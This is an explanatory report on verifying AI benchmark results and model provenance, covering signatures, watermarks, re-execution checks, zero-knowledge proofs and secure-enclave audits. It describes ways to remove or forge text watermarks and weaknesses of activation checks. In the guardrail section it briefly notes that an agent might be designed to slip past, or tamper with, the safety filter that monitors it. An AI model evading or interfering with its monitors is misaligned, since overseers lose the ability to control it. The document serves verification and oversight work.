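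Signed weights would have narrowed the dispute over Reflection 70B. If its creator had signed them before announcing the results, outsiders could have checked his claim that the upload was faulty, but not whether the signed files had produced the announced scores. An evaluator that runs the weights itself can verify the signature when it loads them. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the evaluator would need evidence of what those machines loaded, and secure hardware may be able to sign that evidence.

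### Signed responses

Most evaluators receive answers from an endpoint and never see the model's files. Flores (2026) notes that such answers carry no verifiable statement of what produced them. His proposed internet standard, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, would have the provider sign each answer, together with the model's name and the time.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to add signatures to existing endpoints. The user sends a prompt with a random number, and the provider signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the complete answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, a hash chain that begins with the request covers them all, so a missing or reordered piece breaks the chain.

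Signing answers would be effective against dishonest resellers. If OpenAI signed every answer from GPT-5, a reseller that substituted a cheaper model could not produce OpenAI's signature. But a provider can put a small model's name on a larger model's answer and sign it. Guan says that a signature does not prove which weights the provider used or rule out a hidden prompt.

A signature can also leave unclear where the prompt ends and the output begins. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the company signs a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. Someone could therefore move the last sentence of the prompt to the start of the output without invalidating the signature. In a mathematics test, this could make a human's hint look like the model's own idea. Hashing the prompt and the output separately, as Guan does, prevents this.

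Someone who collects 27 signed sets of answers can still show only the best. A provider could make this harder by numbering the answers it gives to each account and including the number in the signature. Missing answers would then leave gaps in the numbering, although using a second account would hide them.

### Notarised web sessions

Few providers sign their answers, but users can sometimes get similar evidence without the provider's help. An ordinary secure web connection (TLS) lets the user check that data came from the right server. The user can't prove this to anyone else, because the user's computer and the server share the keys that protect the data, and the user could have used those keys to forge the server's messages.

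TLSNotary, a protocol from a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, splits the user's keys with a third party called a notary. The user and the notary have to cooperate to encrypt each request and decrypt each reply, so the user can't forge a reply alone. The notary signs commitments to the conversation without seeing its contents. Afterwards the user can reveal all or part of the text and prove that it came from, say, OpenAI's server, without any changes to the server.

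A research group could use TLSNotary to show that its answers really came from the company it named. TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* makes clear that the transcript's authenticity depends on the notary, so the evaluator should choose the notary or act as the notary itself. The evaluator should also insist on seeing the whole request except the account password, because a group that could hide part of the prompt could hide a human hint in it. Like a signed response, the transcript does not prove which model the company ran.

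The method requires large uploads for long tests. According to a forecast in the project's documentation, after an upgrade planned for 2025, users would have to upload about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte received. A question of two kilobytes with an answer of four would require about 45 megabytes, so 500 separate sessions would require about 23 gigabytes. That is feasible, but agents often resend their whole history with every step, and a single step with a 400-kilobyte history would require about four gigabytes.

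### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed notes in a file's metadata that record how the file was made or edited. They follow an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software use. Anthropic attaches them to images and some other files that Claude produces.

When a developer demonstrates an image generator, a C2PA credential could confirm which company's tool handled a picture, but not how many others the developer discarded. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the credential. C2PA also does not cover plain text, which is the form of most benchmark answers.

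### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying and pasting. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text adds one by changing how a language model makes random choices between words. Claude uses a version of this method.

Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "overcast" or "grey". In a simplified version of SynthID, the software draws two candidate words from the model's probabilities. It then uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which is as unpredictable as a coin toss to anyone without the key. The software picks the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random.

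Half the time both draws produce the same word, so the winner's average score is 0.5. When the words differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates scored 0, so its average score is 0.75. Over many choices, the marked text averages 0.625, while text written without the key averages 0.5. The full method runs several rounds of these contests for each word.

To detect the mark, whoever holds the key recalculates the scores and averages them. With 400 choices, the standard error is 0.5/√400, or 0.025. An average of 0.625 would be five standard errors above 0.5, which is very unlikely by chance.

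The same calculation explains why watermarks are weak on many benchmarks. If only one word is correct, both draws produce it, and choosing between them adds no evidence of the watermark. A multiple-choice answer of a single letter therefore contains almost no evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the mark is sparser in factual passages and usually in code.

An older family of watermarks uses a key to divide the vocabulary into green and red words at each step, and makes the green words more likely. The detector checks whether the text has more green words than expected by chance.

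### Removing and forging watermarks

Rewriting a text usually removes its watermark. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, had a language model rewrite 192 passages in which they had detected the SynthID watermark. The watermark became undetectable in 178 of them, and 170 of these also passed an automatic quality check. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI's watermark is detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages before any changes.

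Other studies of SynthID disagree about how easy the watermark is to remove. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report that paraphrasing removed the mark in 58 of 59 cases, but their detector had already missed it in 24 of 30 unedited passages. The detector also flagged 5.4% of their paraphrased human texts. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best attack succeeded on only 14% of samples. An attack counted as successful only if the score fell below 0.5, and about half of unmarked texts would probably score above that, so the 14% figure likely understates how often the attack removed the mark.

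Forging a watermark is harder, but possible. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who could query a model with a green-list watermark worked out enough of the pattern to write new text that the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the time, but only 47% to 64% of the forgeries were also of acceptable quality. *DITTO* (2025) forged SynthID's mark by training another model on marked text.

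A watermark can be much easier to forge when attackers can see the detector's detailed scores. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that attackers who could see a score for every word forged one green-list watermark in up to 79% of attempts, compared with about 1% at most when they saw only a yes-or-no answer. The researchers propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing one. An attacker who uses the public key to forge the watermark strengthens only half of it, and the provider can detect the imbalance. Attackers who knew about this defence still succeeded in up to 45% of attempts.

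### Watermarks as evidence about a test

The most promising use of watermarks in evaluation is to catch a developer that secretly forwards questions to a rival's model. If a supposedly new model's long answers carried Claude's watermark, that would suggest forwarding. However, the model might instead have been trained on Claude's answers, and *DITTO* shows that a model can pick up a watermark this way. A developer that expected the check could try to evade it by having its own model rewrite each answer.

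Watermarks also cover only some outputs. OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the European Union, but customers who use its models through an endpoint must opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). A developer who wanted to hide the source of its outputs would leave the mark off. Some older Claude models may not produce a reliable mark when the user changes the temperature, as evaluators often do. Anthropic's detector is open only to approved organisations, including independent researchers.

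A watermark is much weaker evidence that a model did the intellectual work. Anthropic says the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A mathematician could put a complete proof in the prompt and ask the model to reword it. The result could carry a strong, genuine watermark even though the whole argument came from the mathematician.

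## Re-running the model and proving the computation

A signed answer shows which company vouched for it, but not which model produced it. Anyone who has the model's weights can check this by re-execution, which means running the model again on the same input to see whether it could have produced the recorded output. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret can instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Generating a proof takes much more computation than re-execution, which usually takes less than the original run.

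### Reproducing an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the software around the model picks one partly at random. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A checker with the weights, the complete input, the settings and the seed should therefore be able to reproduce every token.

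Many systems pick the token by adding noise to the logits. If token i has the logit ℓᵢ, the seed supplies the noise gᵢ and the temperature is T, the software picks the token with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

Suppose T is 1, the logits for "yes" and "no" are 2.0 and 1.8, and the seed supplies noise of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the model writes "no". If someone later changes the answer to "yes", the developer cannot attribute the change to randomness, because anyone who uses the same seed will get "no".

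Checking an answer is also faster than generating it. A model has to finish each token before it starts the next, but a checker already has the whole answer and can calculate the logits at every position in one pass. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation.

For an agent, the checker would feed the recorded tool results back to the model instead of repeating every web search. This confirms what the model wrote in response to those results, but not that the results were genuine.

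### Why identical runs differ

Cai and colleagues found that exact re-runs often fail in practice. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

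The errors in a language model are tiny, but they occasionally swap the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores, which can change the rest of the answer.

The order of the additions varies because a server handles users' requests in batches and splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause in September 2025, according to Willison (2025). Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit, 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers. Different chips and software versions add more variation.

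To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building this into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, which sells a code-editing model, reports that all the answers then matched, with a slowdown of about 34%. A commercial service might not accept that slowdown, but it matters little for a single test, so an evaluator could reasonably require this method.

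A checker still needs the same type of chip and the same software to get an exact match. If either differs, the checker must decide how large a mismatch to accept.

### TOPLOC

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a compressed trace of the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing an answer. After every 32 tokens, the provider selects the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, which are the least affected by rounding errors. The last layer of the smallest model tested has 4,096 activations.

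The provider then finds a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each pairing an activation's position in the layer with its value. Storing the polynomial takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations.

The checker runs the model over the finished text and selects its own 128 largest activations at the same places. For each one, it uses the position to read the provider's value from the polynomial, then compares the two values. Computers store these numbers in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

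| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the declared model on different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to avoid discussing poverty | At least 74 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

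The mantissas also showed when a provider used 16-bit numbers instead of the 32-bit ones the checker expected. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed alterations in these experiments. But they chose the limits after analysing some of the same results, so error rates could be higher on other models and machines. They also warn that 8-bit precision is hard to tell from 16-bit, and that slight retraining or a minor change to the prompt is much harder to detect than the alterations in the table.

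*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check answers from untrusted computers that were helping to train a model. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the answers. The project could save more time by checking only a random selection, paying for valid work and penalising invalid work. Since contributors couldn't predict which answers the project would check, they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

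TOPLOC has a serious gap when used to verify a benchmark score. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can write any text, run the declared model over it and store the resulting activations. The activations will match perfectly even though the model did not generate the text. If a contractor wrote 50 of the 500 answers in the running example, all 50 could pass.

### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, addresses this by checking the choice of each token. The provider stores nothing beyond the text, the settings and the seed. The checker calculates the logits at every position, adds the noise from the same seed and works out which token it would have picked. If the recorded token is t and the checker's choice is c, the recorded token's score is

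(ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀) − (ℓₜ + T × gₜ).

The score is zero when the two tokens match, which happens for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. In the earlier example, a checker with a different chip might calculate logits of 2.01 for "yes" and 1.79 for "no". It would still pick "no", so a recorded "yes" would score 2.69 − 2.31 = 0.38. The checker caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on various machines.

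The table shows how often an altered run had a higher average score than an honest one. Guessing would give 50%. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three the researchers tested.

| Alteration | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Model's memory of earlier text rounded to 8 bits | 83.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
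| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

Detection is harder if the checker allows very few false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test did no better than guessing on the temperature change, even with 10,000 tokens. This was partly because the tolerance had to cover two types of chip. When the checker used the same equipment as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all four alterations.

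The wrong-seed result is the best guide to detecting undeclared human help. If text from the right model stands out within about 100 tokens because it used another seed, a contractor's 300-word answer should stand out too, although Karvonen and colleagues did not test human writing. A small edit, such as a single corrected number in a long answer, could still pass for ordinary noise unless the provider and checker used deterministic software and could compare the answers exactly. Even in honest runs of the smaller Qwen3-8B, the checker's settings would have ruled out about one token in 2,000 entirely.

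A second method, Activation-DiFR, stores a few random combinations of the activations. It detected 4-bit rounding almost perfectly from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. But like TOPLOC, it can't catch a provider that calculates the activations for text the model didn't choose.

Checkers can use Token-DiFR without a seed at temperature zero, because the software adds no noise there. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, sending each the same 2,000 prompts. Results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with what those companies advertised, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of their difference. So a mismatch is evidence of a different set-up, which may be innocent. A match at temperature zero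 isn't conclusive either, since a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

Both DiFR methods require the model's weights, whereas the statistical tests on endpoints need only a sample of trusted answers. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the check itself or give a trusted auditor access to the weights.

### Re-running a random sample

An auditor doesn't need to re-run a whole test. Suppose a model answered 440 of 500 questions correctly and somebody then changed ten wrong answers to correct ones, which lifted its score from 88% to 90%. If the auditor re-runs n answers chosen at random, the chance of missing all ten changes is roughly

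(1 − n/500)¹⁰.

| Answers re-run | Chance of catching at least one change, if each re-run reveals a change | The same, if a re-run reveals a change only half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 40% |
| 100 | 90% | 65% |
| 150 | 97% | 80% |

The usual calculation assumes that a re-run always reveals a change. This is reasonable when the software is deterministic or the replacement answer is long. For a small edit checked on different equipment, the last column may be more accurate, but nobody has measured how often a re-run reveals such an edit.

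The auditor can improve the odds a little by sampling only answers marked correct, because a developer would cheat only to raise its score. If 450 answers are marked correct, re-running 50 of them has about a 70% chance of catching a change. The auditor should choose the sample only after the developer has handed over all 500 answers or committed to them with a hash. Otherwise the developer could change only answers that the auditor won't check.

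### How to prove a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer could prove a benchmark score without giving anyone its weights. The developer first commits to the weights W by publishing their hash, H(W). Software then turns the model into arithmetic constraints, equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is right. If one step is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are weights, the constraints are

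a = w₁ × x₁, b = w₂ × x₂, and y = a + b.

A model with only 250,000 weights needed 9.4 million constraints. For each question, the developer proves that it knows weights that have the hash H(W), satisfy all the constraints and give the stated answer.

Checking a proof is quick because the software turns the constraints into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so comparing them at one random point almost always exposes a false calculation. With a degree of a million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance of missing a false calculation is less than one in 10³².

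The developer can publish all 500 proofs with the answers, and anyone can mark the answers. To keep the answers private, it can produce one further proof that all 500 proofs are valid and that a stated number of answers match the answer key. Outsiders then learn only the score and H(W).

The constraints work with whole numbers, while language models normally use fractions. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the conversion among the main obstacles because it adds work and can lose precision. In *zkPyTorch*, an account of its own proof software, the company Polyhedra Network describes rounding the model's numbers to integers and replacing its more complicated functions with lookup tables. The outputs remained very similar to the original model's. Strictly, though, the proof covers only the rounded version's score, so an evaluator should check that the developer is also selling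 or announcing that version.

### What proofs cost

South and colleagues took 2,781 seconds per token to prove the computation of nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 weights. Checking the proof took less than three seconds, but creating it required a 219-gigabyte file. They acknowledged that this ruled out using the method on leading models.

Later systems are much faster. The table shows roughly how long each system would take to prove 500 answers of 400 tokens, assuming its reported speed stays constant.

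| System | Model | Reported speed | Time for 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds per token | 18 years |
| Polyhedra Network, 2025 | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds per token on one processor thread | 347 days |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | 19 hours |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | 39 hours |
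| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second on one H100 chip | 1 hour |

The 150-second figure for Llama-3 also appears in a 2025 paper on the International Association for Cryptologic Research's ePrint archive. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the published figures by the IT company noze, points out that the paper doesn't describe how its researchers ran the experiment.

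*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports generating proofs for GPT-2 at 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. Checking took between one and 3.7 seconds. Most of the team works for Lagrange Labs, a company that develops such proofs. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so these speeds are little guide to the time and computing a leading model would need.

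*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) found that existing systems barely speed up when they split one proof over more processor threads. This matters less for a benchmark than for a chatbot, because a developer can prove different answers on different machines and nobody is waiting for a reply.

In early 2026, researchers were still pessimistic about proving the computation of large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) said such proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Both papers instead propose checks that need less computation.

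In August, the Israeli start-up Attestable contradicted this view by announcing that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that Attestable's three founders are mathematicians, one of whom previously worked at the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence. The speed in the table comes from the company's own technical post, which noze quotes. The post also reports 77 tokens per second for four shorter texts at once, and less than two-thirds of a second to check a proof.

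If these figures hold up, any AI company could afford to prove a 500-question test. But they come from a vendor, and the post labels them "alpha results". According to noze, Attestable had not named its proof system by August 12 or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurements. Cryptographers therefore couldn't check whether a cheating developer could forge a proof, which matters even more than speed. noze also cautions against treating the gap between 150 seconds per token and 53 tokens per second as a measure of progress, because the models and hardware differed.

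The system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time, which is enough for most exam questions but far too little for a long agent task. Proving a task of 100 million tokens would also take 22 days at 53 tokens per second.

Developers can reduce the computation needed by proving only part of a test. South and colleagues suggest that a provider answer immediately and produce a proof later if somebody challenges the answer. In the 500-question example, the developer could commit to its weights and all its answers, and the evaluator could then demand proofs for 150 answers chosen at random. This would take less than a third of the computation needed to prove all 500, and if ten answers were false, it would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one. Secure enclaves would take even less computation, but they require trust in the hardware.

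### Other models, hidden hints and unreported runs

A hash identifies a set of weights, but it does not show whether a customer's product uses them. A developer could prove a score for a large model and then sell a smaller one under the same name. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can check them against the proven hash. For a closed model, South and colleagues propose that customers ask for proofs of their own answers, which would have to contain the same hash. Each proof would cover only one answer, so customers would need to keep requesting proofs, preferably at random.

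A proven score also shows only that some model achieved that score. A developer could train a model on the answer key and then prove that it answered every question correctly. To prevent this, the evaluator can require a hash of the weights before releasing the questions.

Re-execution and proofs both take the prompt as given, so an answer that relied on a human hint in the prompt would pass either check. The evaluator still has to read the whole prompt and, for an agent, the tool results, because a person could have typed a tool result by hand.

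Neither method can reveal runs that the developer left out. A developer could run the test with 27 different seeds and prove only the run that scored best. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the seeds after the developer has committed to the weights, because on deterministic software the same model, prompt, settings and seed always give the same answer. The evaluator would also have to fix the prompts and scaffold in advance.

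## Attestation by secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner. It can provide evidence similar to a zero-knowledge proof with far less computation, but only to someone who trusts the chip's manufacturer. Researchers published several cheap attacks in 2025, so that person must now also trust the people who can physically reach the machine.

### How an enclave identifies its software

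The owner of an ordinary computer can read or change anything in its memory. A processor with an enclave encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips, and no software on the machine can read the encryption key. Early enclaves had room only for small, specially written programs. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

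Isolation keeps the owner out of the enclave, but outsiders also need to know what software is running inside it. As the enclave starts, the chip builds a hash chain from the pieces of software that load. The final hash is the measurement, m.

The manufacturer has also built a secret key into the chip. The chip uses it to certify another key, which signs a statement called an attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe what the statement contains when a program in the enclave turns an input x into an output r. It gives the measurement m and the hash

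d = H(x ‖ r).

Anyone who receives the answer can check that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that m matches a measurement they calculated from the published code, and that d matches the prompt and answer they have. They should also send a random number for the enclave to include in the attestation, because otherwise the provider could reuse an old one.

Jin and colleagues tested this check by changing a line of the program ten times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times. The check detected every change. An attestation took about a tenth of a second to create and five milliseconds to verify.

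### An attested run of the 500 questions

Suppose a developer wants to keep its weights secret and an auditor wants to keep its 500 questions secret. They could use an enclave to run the test as follows.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run and mark the test, and both read its code.
2. A new enclave loads the program and creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes one of them in an attestation and keeps the other inside.
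3. Both parties check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its weights, and the auditor its questions, so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the model on the questions and marks the answers, with no outside connections.
5. The enclave signs a statement that contains the score, 450, and the hashes of the model, the test and the program.
6. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

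If the hardware works and the program is sound, the result is strong evidence of identity, exclusivity and integrity. Nobody can type in an answer during the run or edit one before marking. The developer never sees the questions, so they stay private for the next test. ARC Prize, by contrast, has to send its questions to the companies' endpoints.

The auditor also learns how many times the developer took the test, because each new enclave has new keys and the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for every run. The auditor can't count runs this way on a public benchmark, so the developer could run it in many enclaves and publish only the best attestation.

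The program should release as little as possible, because detailed outputs could reveal the questions or the weights. Limiting the output is harder when an auditor wants to examine the model's internal workings. Tinfoil (2026), a company that rents out enclaves, describes a design from the think tank Pour Demain that gives auditors limited access to those workings while restricting and monitoring the data they take out.

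### The Attestable Audits prototype

For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Cambridge using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The prototype ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs language models. They rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits so that it would fit in the enclave's memory.

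The team gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke harmful replies). The last row of the table applies the measured speeds to 500 answers of 400 tokens.

| | Enclave, four processor cores | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
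| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Time for 500 answers | 30 hours | 27 hours | 17 minutes |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of running the model in the enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it required a larger rented machine. The lack of a GPU explains most of the remaining difference.

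In the Cambridge design, a developer can compress its model inside an enclave, which then signs the hashes of both versions. The attested score is the compressed model's. The signatures prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two would get the same score. The uncompressed model, run on the GPU, scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, partly because it could also work with longer texts.

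An attestation covers only what the program puts into it. The paper's pseudocode for the audit signs the hashes of the model and test but omits the score. This is probably a slip, since the text describes the score as part of the attestation. In a real system, the same mistake would let anyone attach a false score to a genuine attestation.

### GPU enclaves and the Gemini pilot

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested it with Anthropic and AISI, using the old public model GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and that computation took 71 seconds of that time.

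Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for GPU enclaves. At that rate, the 17-minute test in the table would take less than a minute longer. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished audit system with GPUs to have perhaps a fivefold overhead. These figures are compatible because the lower one covers only the chip, while the higher one covers a whole system. Either overhead would be acceptable for a 500-question test.

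In August 2026, Google DeepMind became the first major developer to announce such a test of its own secret model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running a Gemini Flash-Lite model in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The Singapore institute tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore, according to the pilot's technical account, *Double Blind Evals* (2026).

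OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. Google DeepMind's announcement explained the method but gave no scores. No major developer appears to use enclaves routinely for the scores it publishes with a new model.

Model size is one obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is small, but Gloria Z notes that the leading models are too large for a single enclave. Developers have to spread these models over many GPUs and encrypt the traffic between the GPUs. Trask and colleagues warn that even the timing of this traffic could leak information about the model.

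### Audits with more than two parties

An audit can involve several organisations that don't trust one another. In AVERI's test, for example, one organisation owned the model, another owned the prompts, and AVERI ran the evaluation. Earlier systems needed a custom protocol for each arrangement.

*Cove*, a framework from 2026, divides an audit into attested steps that the parties can combine in different ways. For instance, one enclave might run a benchmark, and another might serve the model to users and rely on the first enclave's attestation for the score. The prototype ran a private benchmark on Intel's TDX enclaves, using the open-source software dstack.

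The software that verifies attestations also needs to be checked. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* reported that dstack's verification library did not check for revoked certificates and only partly checked for debugging mode, which lets the machine's owner look inside an enclave. A user who relied on such a library might accept an attestation that proved nothing. The library was outside the scope of the main review, and zkSecurity recommended auditing it separately.

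### Checking the service after the audit

In the Cambridge design, the service also runs in an enclave, so that customers can check whether the product runs the audited model. The service downloads the audit's attestation from the public log when it starts, and shuts down if the developer tries to load a model with a different hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, prompt, answer and audit result. This rules out model substitution for that answer, whereas statistical tests can only show that substitution is unlikely.

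Some commercial services already offer part of this. The AI company Cohere describes a service for keeping customers' data private, in which their software can verify the processor and the GPU before sending any data. To connect such a service to a benchmark score, the developer would have to publish the model's hash with the score, and the measured program would have to check that hash.

Few people will verify attestations by hand. Participants in the 2024 pilot wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes one automatic check, in which the key to the weights is released only after the enclave has been verified. This protects a developer whose model runs on a customer's machines, but it doesn't protect a customer from a developer who wants to deceive them.

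As with zero-knowledge proofs, a few random checks can protect every customer, as long as customers ask for the attestation only after they receive the answer. If they check 1% of answers, a provider that generated 300 answers outside the enclave would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one check, though it might blame the first failure on a technical fault.

These checks don't reveal what else the provider is doing. Gloria Z points out that a machine's operator could start another enclave beside the attested one, with a different model and no monitoring. Customers who check their own answers would be safe from it, but the developer could use the second enclave for unreported test runs.

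### Code that nobody has read

A measurement identifies a program without showing what the program does. If the agreed code contains a line that adds 20 to every score, the enclave will sign the inflated result. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the program in the enclave was built from it. The best way to confirm this is to build the program independently and check that its hash matches the measurement, but most software comes out slightly different each time it is built, so auditors often have to trust a build service.

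The measurement also has to cover everything that affects the result. In the 500-question test, the program might read the model's hidden instructions from a settings file that the chip had not measured. The developer could then add hints to that file without changing m. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design.

Some developers will refuse to show anyone their code. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which is separate from the Cambridge project, proposes a way to audit such code without revealing it. One enclave builds the program from the secret code and signs the code's hash together with the program's measurement. An audit tool then examines the same code inside an enclave, which signs the tool's verdict. Outsiders learn that the program they are using passed the audit. They still have to trust the audit tool, which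 may miss a problem that a person would notice.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

A program may do its job badly even if everyone has read its code and the attestation is genuine. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's messages and block unsafe ones. A developer might advertise a guardrail and then switch it off. In Jin and colleagues' system, the guardrail runs in an enclave that all the agent's messages must pass through. Users can ask for proof that it ran, while the developer's agent stays secret.

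The attestations worked, but the guardrails were unreliable. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were about safe ones. Loki, a fact-checking program, caught 81% of false claims, and 29% of its warnings were wrong. A user could therefore have valid proof that a guardrail had checked and approved an answer that was in fact dangerous.

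Publishing the guardrail's code also lets a dishonest developer study it and design an agent to get past it. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might even interfere with the guardrail directly. Jin and colleagues conclude that their system should not be advertised as a proof of safety, and they recommend that users insist on guardrails that independent researchers have tested. This seems sensible, but it moves most of the work of establishing safety outside the enclave.

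The same problem arises with benchmark scores. An attestation would show that a marking program gave the model 450 points, even if the program accepted every answer longer than a sentence.

### Agents that need a network

Exclusivity is easy to protect while the enclave has no outside connections, but many agents need the web or a model that runs elsewhere. Jin and colleagues' agent, for example, used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's endpoint. The enclave can confirm which server it connected to but not which model that server ran, as with a notarised web session.

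Their guardrail, Llama Guard 3, had the same weakness because it ran outside the enclave, which reached it through the OpenRouter gateway. The attestation therefore proved that the program had requested a classification from Llama Guard, but not that Llama Guard had produced the one it received.

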